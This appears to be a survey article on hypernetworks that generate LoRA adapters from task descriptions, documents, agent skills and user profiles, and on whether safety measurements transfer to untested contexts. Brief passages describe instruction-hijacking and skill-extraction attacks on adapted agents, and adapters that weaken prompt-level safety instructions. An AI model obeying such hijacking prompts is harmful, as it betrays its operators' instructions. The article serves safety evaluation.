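# Generated Adapters: Producing Model Weights from Context, and Whether Safety Carries Over to Unseen Contexts

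## Adapters, hypernetworks and what counts as an unseen context

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers often customise a model by leaving its weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones, called an adapter. They normally train each adapter on examples. A generated adapter instead comes from another neural network, the generator, which produces it in a single pass from a task description, a document or a customer's profile.

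Suppose a company sells chatbots built this way. Each customer uploads a page about its business, tone and house rules, and the service generates an adapter for that customer in under a second. Fifty thousand customers sign up, and the company's safety team tests a few hundred of the resulting models by sending each one harmful requests and counting how often it complies. The team learns something about those models, but it is much less clear whether it learns anything about the rest. Direct safety measurements on generated adapters are scarce, and much of the relevant evidence comes from adapters trained in the ordinary way, models merged from several others, or personalisation by text alone.

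### Low-rank adaptation

Most current adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, describes as the leading method for adjusting a large network through a small number of weights. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping such a matrix W fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to it:

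W' = W + αBA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, then B has 4096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns, where r is the rank. The number α sets the strength of the change. (Hu and colleagues divide α by r; the form above includes that division in α.) At rank 8, A and B together hold 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, which is 1/256 of the about 16.8 million in W.

A bottleneck limits what the added term can do. The term compresses an incoming vector of 4096 numbers to eight and then expands it again, so it can respond to at most eight directions in its input. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. A small adapter can change behaviour a great deal, so its size is not a good reason to assume it is safe.

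LoRA also made it easier to store many variants of one model and switch between them. In one GPT-3 configuration, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised models then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Switching between two variants means subtracting one BA and adding the other.

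### Generators of adapters

Apart from storage, each ordinary LoRA adapter still needs its own data and its own training run. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, removes this need. The context c is whatever the hypernetwork takes as input, and H(c) is the adapter it produces. If θ stands for the frozen weights of the base model, the customised model has weights θ + H(c). *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) writes the weights this way for a hypernetwork that turns documents into adapters.

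*Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) is an early, simple example. It uses a hypernetwork to help a language model handle dialects for which the researchers had no data. The context is a list of numbers, one per grammatical feature, taken from linguists' records: 1 if the dialect requires the feature, 0.3 if it is rare, 0 if it is absent or undocumented. The hypernetwork joins this list to a code for a layer of the model, applies two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step between them, and outputs the entries of that layer's thin matrices.

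Xiao and colleagues trained the hypernetwork by repeatedly picking a dialect, generating an adapter for it and running sentences in that dialect through the adapted model. They measured how far the model's internal representations were from those of the same sentences in Standard American English, then updated the hypernetwork's weights to reduce that distance. The adapters are not trained directly. To generate an adapter for a dialect outside the four used in training, the hypernetwork needs only a list of that dialect's features.

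David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le named hypernetworks in 2016. In *MoEGen*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace later work through HyperFormer, which in 2021 generated adapters conditioned on a task, and Hyperdecoders, which in 2022 conditioned them on individual inputs. A task identifier doesn't help with a task that was absent from the generator's training, so *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) gave the hypernetwork a written description instead. These systems all generated an older type of adapter, small extra layers inserted into the network. Later systems generated LoRAs for language models. They include the dialect system and, after it, *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), which generates a LoRA from a sentence or so about the task. By late 2026, the contexts listed in *vSFT* (2026) also included code repositories and the skill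 files of AI agents.

For most of that time the base models were small. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work used base models of at most 14 billion parameters, and it generates adapters for a model with 284 billion. So the company with fifty thousand customers could now run its service on a model of commercial size.

### The alternatives, and what a tester can do with them

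The obvious alternative is to put the customer's page in the prompt before every question. According to *SHINE* (2026), a long prompt slows each answer and uses up input space, while training a separate adapter requires computation, tuning and storage. Charakorn and colleagues measured the difference in memory use with their document generator. Answering a question about a text of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in the prompt, and under 50 megabytes with its content in an adapter.

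Training one adapter per context is still an option. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) describes a company that trains models for individual users and updates them as information changes. But training an adapter is much slower than generating one. On a reading-comprehension test, Charakorn and colleagues needed 631 seconds to train an adapter for a passage with 100 practice questions, and about 9 seconds even when they trained on the question they were going to ask. Their generator took 0.09 seconds. *LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a different generator that takes under 0.6 seconds.

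A third option is to train a set of adapters in advance and choose among them or blend them. Zeng and colleagues point out that storage then grows with the size of the set, and that adaptation cannot go beyond what the set contains.

That last limitation makes testing easier. If the service always picks one adapter from a stored set of 200, the team can test all 200, though these tests don't cover blends of adapters. Training an adapter for each customer leaves a few minutes in which the team might test it. Prompting also creates untested contexts, since every customer's page is different and can lead the model to do things it otherwise wouldn't, but all customers share the same weights. A generator offers testers none of these advantages. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes such a system and describes the weights it could produce as "effectively infinite", although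 what it stores stays fixed in size. That range is a selling point, but it also means that a team can't test all the weights in advance.

### The quantity the safety team wants

The team needs a safety property, which is a claim about behaviour that a measurement could show to be false. One such property uses a fixed list of harmful requests and a fixed judge, human or automatic, to decide whether each response is harmful. The harmful-response rate h(c) is the share of those requests that the model with weights θ + H(c) answers harmfully. If a customer's model gives harmful answers to 3 of 200 requests, h(c) is 1.5 per cent, and the property "h(c) is below 2 per cent" holds for that customer on that list under that judge. With a different list or a stricter judge, h would be different.

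The notation leaves out some choices about deployment. Devine and colleagues use the same adapter either alone, for speed, or with the original document still in the prompt, for accuracy. The weights are identical in both cases, but h may differ because the prompt does. In Zeng and colleagues' system, each prompt produces its own adapter, so a harmful request helps determine the weights used to answer it, and there is no fixed customer model to test with 200 requests. Hernández-Lobato's design revises the weights during a conversation, so c has to include the conversation so far, and a test at the first turn does not cover later turns.

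The context may even contain the safety rules. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", that is, for moving from the prompt into the weights. An error by the generator could then remove the instruction meant to keep h low.

The central question is what the team can infer about h at untested contexts after measuring it at a few hundred, c₁, c₂ and so on. If the team chose the tested customers at random, it can estimate the share of all customers whose models fail, within limits that tighten quickly when failures are rare. Any claim about a particular untested customer also requires a reason to think that h at one context constrains h at another.

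### Interpolation, recombination, extrapolation

A context can be "unseen" because it was absent from the generator's training data or from the safety tests. A customer's page may have been in the training data but not the tests, or the reverse. In either case, it matters how the new context relates to those used in training or testing.

Interpolation means using the generator on a context that lies between seen ones by some stated measure. In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues trained a document generator on texts of 32 to 256 tokens. Using that generator on a new text of 150 tokens would be interpolation by length.

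Recombination puts familiar elements together in a new combination. For example, if the seen customers include a bank that serves people in Polish and a pharmacy that serves them in English, a Polish-language pharmacy is a recombination. Machine-learning researchers call success on such contexts compositional generalization. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses generated adapters to pursue it in models that process sound.

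Extrapolation takes in an element, or a range of values, that no seen context covers. The same document generator, given 40,000 tokens after training on at most 256, is extrapolating in length. (It still managed to store a number planted in the text almost perfectly, so extrapolation is not a synonym for failure.)

These labels depend on the measure. The 150-token text is interpolation by length but may be extrapolation by subject. If the measure is a text embedding, the list of perhaps a thousand numbers that software uses to represent a passage's meaning, practically every new customer falls outside the tested region, because a few hundred points cannot enclose any volume in a thousand dimensions.

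Xiao and colleagues measure two of these relations. The first is the average distance between the new dialect's feature list and those of the training dialects. The second, coverage, is the proportion of the new dialect's features that the training dialects together supply. Suppose the new dialect has three features at strengths 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the training dialects' strengths add up to 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The shortfall is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 out of a total of 1.9, so coverage is about 63 per cent. That part can be recombined from the training dialects, while the remaining 37 per cent requires extrapolation.

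Average distance and coverage can rank sets of training dialects differently. For Colloquial Singaporean English, the four training dialects with the smallest average distance (0.209) covered only 65.7 per cent of its features, while a slightly more distant set (0.219) covered 87.8 per cent. Mean scores on a set of language-understanding tasks were nearly the same for the two sets (72.6 and 72.8, against 72.1 with no dialect adapter), so this experiment does not show which measure matters more. Coverage can also overstate how well the training dialects represent a feature. It adds up the feature's strength in each dialect, so four dialects in which a feature is rare (0.3 each) count as fully covering a dialect that requires it.

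### Close texts, close adapters, close behaviour

An untested customer's similarity to a tested one does not establish that it will be about as safe, because reasoning this way confuses three kinds of closeness.

Text similarity is the easiest kind of closeness to compute, and some generators rely on it. *SG-LoRA* (2026) compares a new task description with descriptions of known tasks and uses the most similar ones to guide the adapter it generates. But a similarity score that mostly reflects topic and vocabulary will rate "always check the customer's age" and "never check the customer's age" as close, even though they are opposite instructions.

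Two adapters can have very different entries in A and B and still give the same update BA, so comparing the entries can be misleading. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A, for example, leaves BA unchanged. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A gives the same update as B and A. Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing representative tasks with 111 others, using a library of ordinarily trained adapters. Tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar updates BA, but the similarity of their entries in A and B had almost no correlation with the similarity of their descriptions.

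That result gives the tempting argument some support, at least for its first step from text to adapter. It is a correlation across a library, though, so it is weak evidence about any one pair. What counts as similar also depends on how the adapters were made. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters trained separately on different documents are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their updates point in unrelated directions, while generated adapters for different documents are strongly aligned. A similarity score that would be unusually high for two trained adapters may therefore be ordinary for two generated ones.

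Some of that similarity can be deliberate. Devine and colleagues attach to every adapter a block that does not depend on the document. Each test of an adapter also tests this shared block, so a fault in it should show up early. That could give a safety team some reassurance, but the part that varies with the customer does not get the same repeated testing.

The last kind, closeness of behaviour, is what h measures. Very different weights can behave identically. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, which rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. The dangerous case is the opposite, where similar weights behave differently. A model produces text one token at a time, and whether it begins with a refusal or an answer can depend on which of two tokens has the slightly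 higher score. A small change in the weights may reverse that order for one request and leave hundreds of ordinary answers unchanged.

Some evidence from trained adapters on ordinary tasks suggests that behaviour does not follow topic. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that LoRA training on one dataset can improve or damage results on seemingly unrelated tasks, often against what the similarity of the tasks would suggest. Refusing harmful requests also seems unrelated to nearly everything a customer would write on its page. Spreading a few hundred tests evenly across kinds of business is a sensible way to sample the texts, but the team still has to measure whether h varies by kind of business.

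## Generating an adapter from a task description or a document

Whether h varies between customers depends partly on what the generator has learned to write into an adapter. Developers determine this by choosing the generator's inputs and training objective. Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI built Text-to-LoRA, which generates adapters from task descriptions, and Doc-to-LoRA, which generates them from documents. Later researchers often compare their own systems with these two.

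### From a sentence to two matrices

Suppose a developer types "Sort customer messages into complaints, questions and orders." An embedding model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents the task. (Text-to-LoRA uses a ready-made one, gte-large-en-v1.5, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article about the system.) To specify where in the base model the new weights will go, the generator also holds a learned list of numbers for each layer and another for each type of weight matrix within a layer. To write the adapter for one matrix, it joins the three lists end to end and passes them through a small feed-forward network, which outputs the entries of A and B.

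The same network serves every matrix, and only the layer and type lists change. No calculation has to wait for another, so a computer can run them all as one batch and produce the complete adapter in a single pass. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalising models from a few examples, condenses the procedure to

{(A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L)} = H(t)

where t is the description and L is the number of layers to adapt. That independence has a possible cost. As *LatentSkill* (2026) points out, the network does not explicitly model how a change in one layer interacts with changes in the others.

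Most of the generator's weights are in its output layer, so Charakorn and colleagues tried three designs for it. For the earlier rank-8 example, the largest design outputs all 65,536 entries of A and B at once. The middle one outputs either A or B, and the smallest outputs one row of A or one column of B at a time, which is 4,096 numbers. The three generators have 55 million, 34 million and 5 million weights, according to The Decoder's news article *New method adapts language models without training*.

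### Copying adapters or learning from the task

Text-to-LoRA can be trained in two ways. One uses a library of existing adapters, each paired with a description. The generator produces an adapter from the description, and training adjusts the generator to reduce the difference between that adapter and the stored one. Charakorn and colleagues found that, with nine stored adapters, the generated copies matched the originals on the corresponding tests. They could also compress hundreds of adapters into the generator, although they describe that compression as lossy.

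The other way needs no stored adapters. The generator writes an adapter, the developers insert it into the frozen base model, and the adapted model works through examples of the task. For an input x with correct answer y, the loss is

−log p(y | x; θ + H(t))

which is small when the adapted model gives the correct answer a high probability. As in the dialect system, training updates only the generator. Any adapter that produces the right answers will do, whatever its entries look like.

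Training through the task loss worked better on new tasks than training the generator to copy stored adapters. The Decoder reports an average of 66.3 per cent, against 61.8 per cent for copying, and says the researchers attribute the difference to better grouping of similar tasks. Another reason may be that stored adapters for similar tasks can have quite different entries in A and B, so a generator trained to copy them learns little that applies to a new task.

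*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) first trained the main model on all the tasks together, with the description attached to each input, and then trained the generator to specialise it. Text-to-LoRA instead leaves the main model frozen throughout, so its adapters have to supply both the general improvement and the specialisation. Text-to-LoRA's benchmark scores give some idea of how much of each the adapters supply.

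*LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports scores for a generator trained on 479 tasks, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. The benchmarks test reasoning and similar skills, and the eight-benchmark comparison excludes a mathematics test and a coding test.

| Model | Average on ten benchmarks (%) | Average on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Base model with the description in its prompt | 60.6 | not given |
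| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| A separate trained adapter for each task | not given | 75.8 |

Text-to-LoRA scores nearly as well as task-specific adapters, which were trained on examples of the task they were tested on. The Decoder reports that it reaches about 98 per cent of their score. That percentage makes the generator's contribution look larger than it is, because the unadapted model already reaches 79 per cent. Task-specific training adds 15.8 points to the unadapted model's score, and the generator adds 13.9, or 88 per cent as much.

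Text-to-LoRA beats the single multi-task adapter by an average of only 1.4 points on the ten benchmarks, gaining 11.9 points over the base model compared with 10.5. A safety team could test the single adapter once, but Text-to-LoRA writes a new adapter for every description. For ordinary reasoning tasks like these, a company would be giving up that convenience for a small average gain, though the gain on an unusual task could be larger. The gain also depends on the description, because one that doesn't fit the task lowers the score.

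### From a document to rank-8 factors

A customer's page contains opening hours, prices and names, which are hard to fit into a single vector. When Charakorn and colleagues gave documents to Text-to-LoRA, the resulting adapters did not store the content well. They attribute this to Text-to-LoRA's narrow training data. Doc-to-LoRA changes the training data, but it also changes the input, so the generator receives information about every token.

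The frozen base model first processes the page, producing a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model used in the main experiments, each list has 2,304 numbers, so a 1,000-token page gives a table of 1,000 rows and 2,304 columns at every layer. The generator takes the table that enters a layer and produces that layer's adapter.

The table grows with the page, but the adapter must have a fixed size. Doc-to-LoRA handles this with cross-attention. The generator has eight learned vectors, called latent queries, that are the same for every document. For each query, it weights every row of the table by how well the row matches the query, then takes the weighted average of the information in the rows. The result is always eight vectors, whether the page has 50 tokens or 5,000. The full system has eight such steps in succession.

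An output layer then turns each of the eight vectors into one row of A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8. Doc-to-LoRA attaches the adapter to one matrix in each layer, the "down projection" that ends the layer's feed-forward block, and learns a separate strength α for each layer. The generator has 309 million trainable weights, far more than Text-to-LoRA has.

Doc-to-LoRA cuts longer documents into chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens in the main experiments and writes a rank-8 adapter for each chunk separately. It then stacks the rows of the A matrices and sets the columns of the B matrices side by side. For n chunks the combined update is

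BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ

with a rank of up to 8n. Training was unstable when the generator had to produce several of these pieces from the beginning. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained it on single chunks for 80,000 steps, and then for 20,000 more on documents cut at random into as many as eight. Adding up chunks also lets the system take documents longer than any in its training.

### Context distillation

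Doc-to-LoRA's training signal comes from context distillation, which trains a model without a text to answer as it would with the text in its prompt. The base model with the page in its prompt is the "teacher". The "student" is the same base model with the adapter and without the page. In its ordinary form, context distillation trains a new set of weights for each page. Charakorn and colleagues instead train one generator across many pages, with the objective

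min_φ 𝔼_c 𝔼_(x,y) KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

Here c is a document from the training collection, x is a question about it, and y is the response that the base model gave to x with c in its prompt. The first p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token at each step of the response, and the second is the student's. Each 𝔼 is an average, first over documents and then over each document's questions and responses. Training leaves θ unchanged and adjusts only φ, the weights of the generator H.

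Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that, according to the page, a shop closes on Mondays, and a customer asks which day it closes. For the token that names the day, the teacher gives "Monday" a probability of 0.9 and "Sunday" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

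Matching all the probabilities gives the generator more information than a single correct token would. Charakorn and colleagues compared the two signals halfway through training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The version trained with the KL objective scored 0.819 and the version trained only to predict the next token scored 0.763, both relative to the base model with the passage in its prompt.

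The researchers built the training collection from about 3.2 million passages, most of them educational web pages. For each web page, a larger model wrote ten questions with answers, and the researchers kept only the questions. Gemma-2-2B then answered them with the page in its prompt, and its token scores became the training targets. Training took about five days on eight high-end GPUs. Using a different base model requires training a new generator.

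After this training, a model adapted by Doc-to-LoRA scored about 0.72 on SQuAD without the passage in its prompt, which is 82.5 per cent of the 0.869 that the base model scored with the passage. The score measures how much the words of the answer overlap, in order, with those of a reference answer. The base model does about as well as the adapted model when a compression tool shortens the passage to 40 per cent of its length. On DROP, which often requires counting or calculating from the passage, the adapted model reached about 66 per cent of the base model's score. In a separate comparison, generating adapters of rank 16 instead of 8 raised the relative SQuAD score from 81.4 to 89.6 per cent.

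Every x in the training collection is a question about the document, such as one about a customer's opening hours, so the collection is unlikely to include harmful requests. The objective does not penalise an adapter that changes the answers to other questions. Developers could add unrelated or harmful requests to the collection, and the target for each would then be the base model's response with the document in its prompt, including any refusal.

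Charakorn and colleagues tested one consequence of this. They generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the SQuAD questions, which the model had to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 0.096, while the base model with the same sentence in its prompt scored 0.201. Ordinary context distillation on that sentence scored 0.211. The researchers suspect that their generator has learned to produce adapters suited to questions about the document, and they suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training. They did not test harmful requests, but the result shows that a harmless context can produce an adapter that damages an unrelated ability.

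### Writing the whole adapter together

Doc-to-LoRA, like Text-to-LoRA, generates each layer's matrices separately. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIK, a generator that produces the matrices for all layers jointly. CLIK cuts the matrices into equal-sized blocks and arranges them in a grid, by layer and by position within the layer. In each of 12 rounds, every block exchanges information with blocks in other layers, blocks in its own layer, and the document. CLIK also uses a learned mixture of activations from all the base model's layers. It is again trained by context distillation.

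To compare the designs fairly, Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA with the same base model, data and adapter size as CLIK. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer). Averaged over six question-answering tests, CLIK scored 30.0 and Doc-to-LoRA 13.6. Without the exchange between blocks, CLIK fell to 11.4. A larger version of Doc-to-LoRA, with as many weights as CLIK, did no better than the small one. CLIK used about three times as much computing time in training, but a variant that used less than Doc-to-LoRA still scored 26.4, so the design seems to help.

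On SQuAD, CLIK scored 46.3, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA 29.6, and the base model with the passage in its prompt 71.1. The retrained Doc-to-LoRA therefore reached only 42 per cent of in-context performance, about half the figure that the Doc-to-LoRA paper reports. Its recall was still fairly high, at 79.1 against 89.6 with the passage in the prompt, but its precision was only 20.2 against 67.4, because the adapted model usually gave the right information within a long answer.

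In this test, an instruction in the prompt to output only the answer raised the precision of the base model with the passage from 14.2 to 67.4. The same instruction raised precision only from 14.2 to 20.2 with a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, and from 15.6 to 39.4 with a CLIK adapter. Zhong and colleagues had trained both generators on questions without format instructions, whereas Doc-to-LoRA's original training data included phrases such as "Answer without any explanation." So these adapters seem to have stored the passage while making the model less responsive to an instruction in its prompt. A safety instruction that the company leaves in the prompt might become less effective in the same way, which is a reason to test it with the adapter in place.

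Zhong and colleagues also tested whether adapters reflect small changes in their source documents. They wrote pairs of passages that differed in one invented fact, then asked the adapter generated from each passage the same question. CLIK's adapters got both answers right for 56.3 per cent of pairs and Doc-to-LoRA's for 22.8 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for the base model with the passages in its prompt. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, CLIK's adapters gave the passage's version 56.1 per cent of the time and the well-known one 32.4 per cent. A customer who changes one line of a page can therefore get a model that still follows the old line or doesn't follow the page at all.

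The adapters in this study did much less damage to unrelated knowledge than those in the study by Charakorn and colleagues. On general-knowledge questions unrelated to the passage, models with CLIK adapters kept 96.4 per cent of the base model's accuracy, and those with retrained Doc-to-LoRA adapters kept 95.6 per cent. The two studies used different base models, training data and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But given how much the results vary, a team can't assume that its own generator would preserve as much accuracy without testing it.

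Much of the adapter that CLIK generates hardly varies from document to document, and most of the variation is in one matrix per layer, the B of the down projection. The CLIK-B variant generates only that matrix and uses the same learned weights for everything else, which cuts the numbers generated per document from 21.2 million to 1.47 million. Because every document shares the same A, the part that varies always responds to the same 16 directions in a layer's input, and only what it adds to the output differs. This could make testing easier, because a team would have a smaller space of possible changes to search, although it is still far too large to cover.

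### Skills for agents

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands or searching the web. Developers often give it skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of work. A skill in the prompt takes up space at every step, so two groups have trained generators to turn skills into adapters. Both use the architecture of SHINE, which generates adapters from documents and uses the base model for much of the encoding.

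*LatentSkill* describes a generator trained in two stages. In the first, the generator converts about 171,000 skill documents into adapters, and the adapted model has to reproduce each document in full, sometimes after the generator has received only the beginning. In the second, the adapted model imitates recorded runs by a stronger agent, OpenAI's o3, on household tasks in a text-based game called ALFWorld and on questions that require searching. Unlike Doc-to-LoRA's context distillation, which trains the adapted model to match the base model's own responses, this second stage trains it to match another model's, including any habits that show up in the recorded runs.

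On ALFWorld tasks of the kind seen in training, the agent succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time with the skill in an adapter, 52.9 per cent with it in the prompt and 43.6 per cent without it. On the benchmark's unseen split, the figures were 69.4, 56.0 and 47.0 per cent. Success on the unseen split peaked at 70.9 per cent with the adapter at half strength and fell to 8.2 per cent at 1.2 times full strength, far below the agent without an adapter. A safety measurement made at one strength may therefore be a poor guide to the same adapter's safety at another.

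*LatentSkill* also reports two security tests, both scored by whether the agent finished its task. In the first, a prompt tries to override the agent's instructions. The completion rate on ALFWorld fell from 52.9 to 8.6 per cent with the skill in the prompt, and from 74.3 to 38.6 per cent with the skill in an adapter. In the second, an attacker tries to extract the text of the skill, and the completion rate with the adapter fell only to 70.0 per cent. That rate doesn't measure how much of the skill leaked, and neither test measures whether the agent would refuse a harmful request.

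In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a similar generator in three stages. It first learns to store about 101,000 skills, with extra weight on code, procedures and instructions. It then learns from examples of models using the skills, and finally from longer runs inside a coding tool, where the model has to inspect files, change code and check the result. Leaving out the second stage did the most harm, lowering the score on SkillEval, a test of agents' use of skills, by 13 points.

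Their ALFWorld results show that a generator used outside its purpose can make the base model perform worse. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the agent succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time without any skill, but only 18.6 per cent of the time with adapters from SHINE's general-purpose generator, which had not been trained on skills. After the first two stages of skill training, the generator's adapters raised success to 93.4 per cent.

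An ordinary LoRA adapter reached 91.2 per cent in the same comparison, so most of that improvement is available without a generator. On SkillEval, the ordinary adapter did better than the generated ones with two of the three base models. With the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, the generated adapters scored 57.8, slightly below the 58.6 of an agent with no skill. Convenience is a stronger reason to generate skill adapters than these scores are.

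Zhao and colleagues also let the system revise its own skills. The agent attempts a task, and a verifier checks the solution. If the solution fails, the system rewrites the skill and generates a new adapter. If it passes, the system blends the adapter into a "global" one that influences later tasks. The revisions raised the score on SkillEval's single-skill tasks from 46.9 to 53.2, and the global adapter raised it to 56.5. The verifier checks only whether the solution meets the task's requirements, so a change that made the agent less safe without making it worse at its task would pass and stay in the weights.

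### Adapters that change during use

*MoEGen* describes the generator mentioned earlier that produces an adapter for each prompt. A frozen encoder represents the prompt, and a router selects a few "expert codes" from a collection (sparse routing). Each code is a short list of numbers, and a shared generator turns the selected codes into the matrices A and B. Developers can therefore add experts without storing a full adapter for each. For a harmful request, the router may select codes that it never selects for ordinary requests, and tests with ordinary requests would then miss those codes.

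*vSFT* uses a supervisor's feedback as the context. The supervisor comments in ordinary language on what the agent has done, and a generator turns the comment into a change in the agent's weights. This repeats while the agent is in use, so tests before deployment don't cover the later weights, as with the design that revises weights during a conversation.

A generator needs training to update an adapter repeatedly. Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK its own previous adapter together with the latest turn of a conversation, without further training. The F1 score on SQuAD dropped to 25.2, compared with 46.3 when the original adapter was kept unchanged. CLIK had learned to generate weights from text and couldn't use weights as input.

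The table compares the seven systems. A safety test here means a test that includes harmful requests or an attack on the model. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| System | Input | Output | Training signal | Safety test reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues | Description of a task | One adapter per description | Match to stored adapters, or correct answers on training tasks | None in the abstract or poster |
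| Doc-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues | Document | Rank-8 adapter per chunk, then their sum | Context distillation | None |
| CLIK, Zhong and colleagues | Document | One rank-16 adapter, written jointly | Context distillation | None in the question-answering, counterfactual or multi-turn tests |
| *LatentSkill* | Written skill | One rank-8 adapter per skill | Reproducing skill texts, then imitating o3's runs | Hijacking and skill extraction, scored by task success |
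| Parametric Skills, Zhao and colleagues | Written skill | One adapter per skill, or per set of skills | Reproducing skill texts, then imitating runs that use them | None in the main text |
| *MoEGen* | Each prompt | One adapter per prompt | — | — |
| *vSFT* | Supervisor's feedback in words | Repeated updates to the agent's weights | — | — |

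## Generating an adapter for a user or a culture

The context can also describe a person. An assistant that drafts someone's product reviews does better if it can imitate their writing, but a developer with millions of users would rather not train an adapter for each one. Researchers have built generators that produce an adapter from a user's history, a description of a national culture or a list of a dialect's grammatical features. They have mostly tested how well the adapted models imitate or understand people, which leaves open whether those models still refuse harmful requests.

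### From a user's history to an adapter

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Profile-to-PEFT. (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) The system starts from a record of what the user has done, such as the tags they gave to films. The base model summarizes the user's habits, and a search tool adds the two past interactions most relevant to the current request. An embedding model turns this profile into a single list of numbers. The generator uses that list to produce a rank-8 adapter, much as Text-to-LoRA does.

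The current request determines which two past interactions are used, so a user's adapter can change from one request to the next, as it does in the system that writes an adapter for each prompt. Using the summary alone lowered accuracy on classification tasks only from 58.1 to 56.2 per cent, so a developer could drop the search for past interactions and test one fixed adapter per user.

In training, the profile comes from a user's earlier interactions, and the loss measures how badly the adapted model predicts the later ones. Tan and colleagues tested the generator on two groups of users who were absent from its training. To form the groups, they clustered users by the similarity of their profile embeddings. The "random" group takes users from every cluster in proportion to its size, so it resembles the training population. For the "out-of-distribution" group, they chose small clusters far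 from the others and excluded those users from training. Each group has up to 200 users per task.

The table gives average accuracy for classification tasks and ROUGE-L for writing tasks. ROUGE-L measures how closely the words of a text match those of a reference text in the same order.

| Method | Accuracy, random users (%) | Accuracy, isolated users (%) | ROUGE-L, random users | ROUGE-L, isolated users |
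|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.5 | 53.2 | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| Base model with the user's whole history in its prompt | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| One adapter shared by all users | 52.2 | 53.6 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| A separate trained adapter for each user | 56.8 | 52.8 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0 | 58.1 | 0.244 | 0.243 |

The generated adapters seem to work equally well for both groups. But the isolated users were easier for the base model, so the adapter improved accuracy by only 4.9 points for them, compared with 7.5 for the other group. Putting the whole history in the prompt did about as well as the adapter for isolated users, though each answer took roughly 14 times as long.

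It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the user. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the profiles, accuracy for isolated users fell to 53.5 per cent, about the level of the shared adapter. They also report, but do not discuss, a test with what they call a random user profile. There accuracy fell only to 57.0 per cent, which would mean that most of the gain comes from learning the task.

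Training on more kinds of users helped more than training on a larger number of users. Raising the number of user clusters from 10 to 50 increased the F1 score for isolated users from about 0.51 to 0.56, while using all the training users instead of a fifth of them made little difference. A service that gains more customers of the same kind may therefore get no better at serving unusual ones.

Each user in these datasets does only one task, so the results can't show whether an adapter made from someone's film tags also changes the model's answers to medical questions or harmful requests.

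### What the training loss rewards

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built at Google that can run on a phone. To save space, it reuses the phone's own language model, with a small adapter attached, to turn a few examples of the user's writing into one list of numbers. Small two-layer networks then convert the list into the matrices A and B. Each network passes its information through only 16 numbers, so every matrix it produces is in effect a weighted sum of 16 learned matrices.

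One step of the training loop goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of users.
2. Draw two separate sets of examples from each user's record.
3. Generate the user's adapter from the first set.
4. Attach the adapter to the frozen base model and calculate the loss on the second set.
5. Average the gradients over the users and update only the generator.

If S is a user's first set and (x, y) is an example from the second, the loop minimises

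𝔼_user 𝔼_(x,y) [ −log p(y | x; θ + H(S)) ]

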